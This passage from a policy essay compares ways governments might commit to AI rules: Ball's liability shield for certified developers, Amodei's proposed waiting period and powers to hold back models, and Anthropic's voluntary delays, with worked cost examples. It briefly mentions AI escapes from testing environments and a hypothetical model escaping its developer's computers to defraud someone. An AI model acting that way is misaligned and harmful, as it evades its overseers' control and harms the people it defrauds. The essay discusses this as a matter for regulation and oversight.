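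The proof that no commitment is needed assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. If companies captured the regulator, or if it feared blame for accidents more than it valued progress, it might move the limit for bad reasons. The model also leaves out sunk investment. A firm that built a data centre for scale 5 would lose money if the limit stayed at 1, and might want assurance that the regulator would raise the limit on good evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would enforce them.

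In June 2026 they thought AI might not need such a policy for some time, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The escapes from testing environments revealed that summer weaken this judgement, but don't show where a limit should be.

### Protection from lawsuits for certified developers

Ball proposes a different bargain, in which the government offers protection from certain lawsuits instead of stable rules. A public commission would license private organisations to write safety and security standards for AI developers. Developers that chose to join would undergo a yearly audit, and in return nobody could sue them under tort law over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

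Ball compares AI to the telephone network. A phone company isn't liable when a customer uses its lines for fraud, and Ball thinks it makes just as little sense to hold an AI developer responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose system.

A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier found that it had broken the standards. People could still sue the developer over harm it caused directly, for example if a model escaped from the developer's computers and defrauded someone. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

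This promise covers procedure and liability but lets the safety standards change. Ball compares it to a constitution, which sets out how people will settle problems without deciding the answers in advance. Certifiers could respond to a new danger without waiting for a legislature, and could drop requirements that no longer made sense.

But victims of misuse would lose a source of compensation, and developers would lose a reason to prevent misuse. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage. A developer that had to pay for the damage would expect to lose $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save it $50 million a year, so it would be willing to spend $30 million on one. With full protection, the developer would save nothing and might not pay for the safeguard unless the certifier required it.

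Ball suggests reducing this problem by protecting developers only when the damage is below some amount, such as $500 million. The developer would then still face the $10 billion claim and buy the safeguard. For catastrophic risks, this is clearly better than full protection, though a company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance.

Competing certifiers, like the auditors under Illinois's law, might win business by being lenient. Ball proposes letting the commission cancel a careless certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every company it had certified. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients. But the threat might not be credible if one certifier covered most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to expose many careful companies to lawsuits at once.

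### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law that would tie the pace of AI development to safety. He considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The law would require companies to carry out risk assessments and tests and to admit outside evaluators. It would also set a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor, and let the government hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards.

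Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains how these would work. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks before releasing a frontier model, and also whenever they began training one or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would have almost the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. States could still pass stricter laws.

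Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one, to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The wait would not itself stop a company from selling the model, so investors would lose less than from a delayed release.

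The wait might not slow progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The estimate depends on one forecasting model, but the reason for the short delay seems sound.

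The power to hold back models could slow progress more, because a pause would have no fixed length. Under this proposal, a company whose model passed a certain level of capability could not train or release it until its safeguards had improved to match. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power companies use for research, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggests that a federal centre decide when a pause is justified.

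This is closer than a fixed wait to the policy Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because the limit would depend on evidence. This trigger could also prevent the first accident, whereas the spaceflight trigger works only after something has gone wrong in flight. But somebody has to decide when safeguards match capabilities, and if the government relied on developers' own tests, developers would have considerable influence over when the trigger applied to them.

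In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow down. That is a good reason to examine Anthropic's proposals carefully and to give a public body the final decision, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong, since even a leading company can sincerely want a rule that binds both itself and its competitors.

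Anthropic has started on some of this voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 additional technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

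These steps require a real sacrifice, but they are not credible commitments. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, and Anthropic could end it whenever it liked. The company chose 14 days, although Amodei, its chief executive, recommended that the law require at least 60. The Straits Times attributes the gap partly to pressure from investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

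A developer that waits alone falls behind rivals that don't wait. A law that applied to all of them would remove most of that disadvantage within the country, much as the binding minimums helped both companies in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Foreign developers could still go ahead, which is one reason Amodei also wants an agreement with China.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading the day it was announced, and Nolan (2026) connects the rise with the news in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have cared more about something else, but it does not support the idea that any restraint on development drives investment away.

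### Comparing the four answers

| Promise | Total in the worked example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Not to tighten | −30 | The government discovers a serious risk and has given up the power to act |
| Not to loosen | 0, or 15 if firms can design for the rule cheaply | A needless or outdated rule stays in force |
| None | 18 − 48*f* | The government acts too late or unpredictably |
| To follow a procedure | 18 − 48*f*, with a smaller *f* if the procedure works | The procedure is too slow, or officials ignore it |

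A promise not to tighten rules is the worst of the four for AI safety. The government gives up its power to respond when that power is most valuable, and investors may not need the promise to build. A promise not to loosen rules is useful for a basic minimum that developers can meet cheaply, such as reporting serious incidents. For rules that are expensive or likely to become outdated, a promise about procedure is better.

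The procedure should make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. In the example, the overall loss is 160 from failing to tighten against a real danger and 40 from tightening needlessly. Suppose a government left to its own judgement misses 30 percent of dangers but never tightens by mistake. The total loss is then 3.6. A trigger that forces it to act on warning signs might cut missed dangers to 10 percent but cause needless tightening in 20 percent of safe cases, which would raise the total loss to 7.6.

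Investors would pay for part of this improvement. The firm's average profit would fall from 21.6 to 13.6, while the average harm to other people would fall from 18 to 6. The firm would still build, because the chance of tighter rules would be only 0.41. But it would not build if the trigger caused many more false alarms.

Advance notice reassures investors, but the delay can allow serious harm in an emergency. If a dangerous project does its 200 units of harm evenly over two years, three months' notice allows 25 units of harm while the firm earns an extra 5, a net loss of 20. A government should be able to act first when the danger is urgent and give the company a prompt hearing afterwards. In other cases, notice lets companies comply at lower cost.

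The government could also compensate firms only for false alarms. In the example with the trigger, it would pay the firm 40 whenever it tightened the rules on a project that later proved safe. This would cost taxpayers 5.6 on average and raise the firm's average profit to 19.2. The firm would still lose money if its project was dangerous, so it would have a reason to choose a safer one. This would work only if an independent body could decide afterwards which alarms had been false, and for some AI risks the evidence may never be clear enough.
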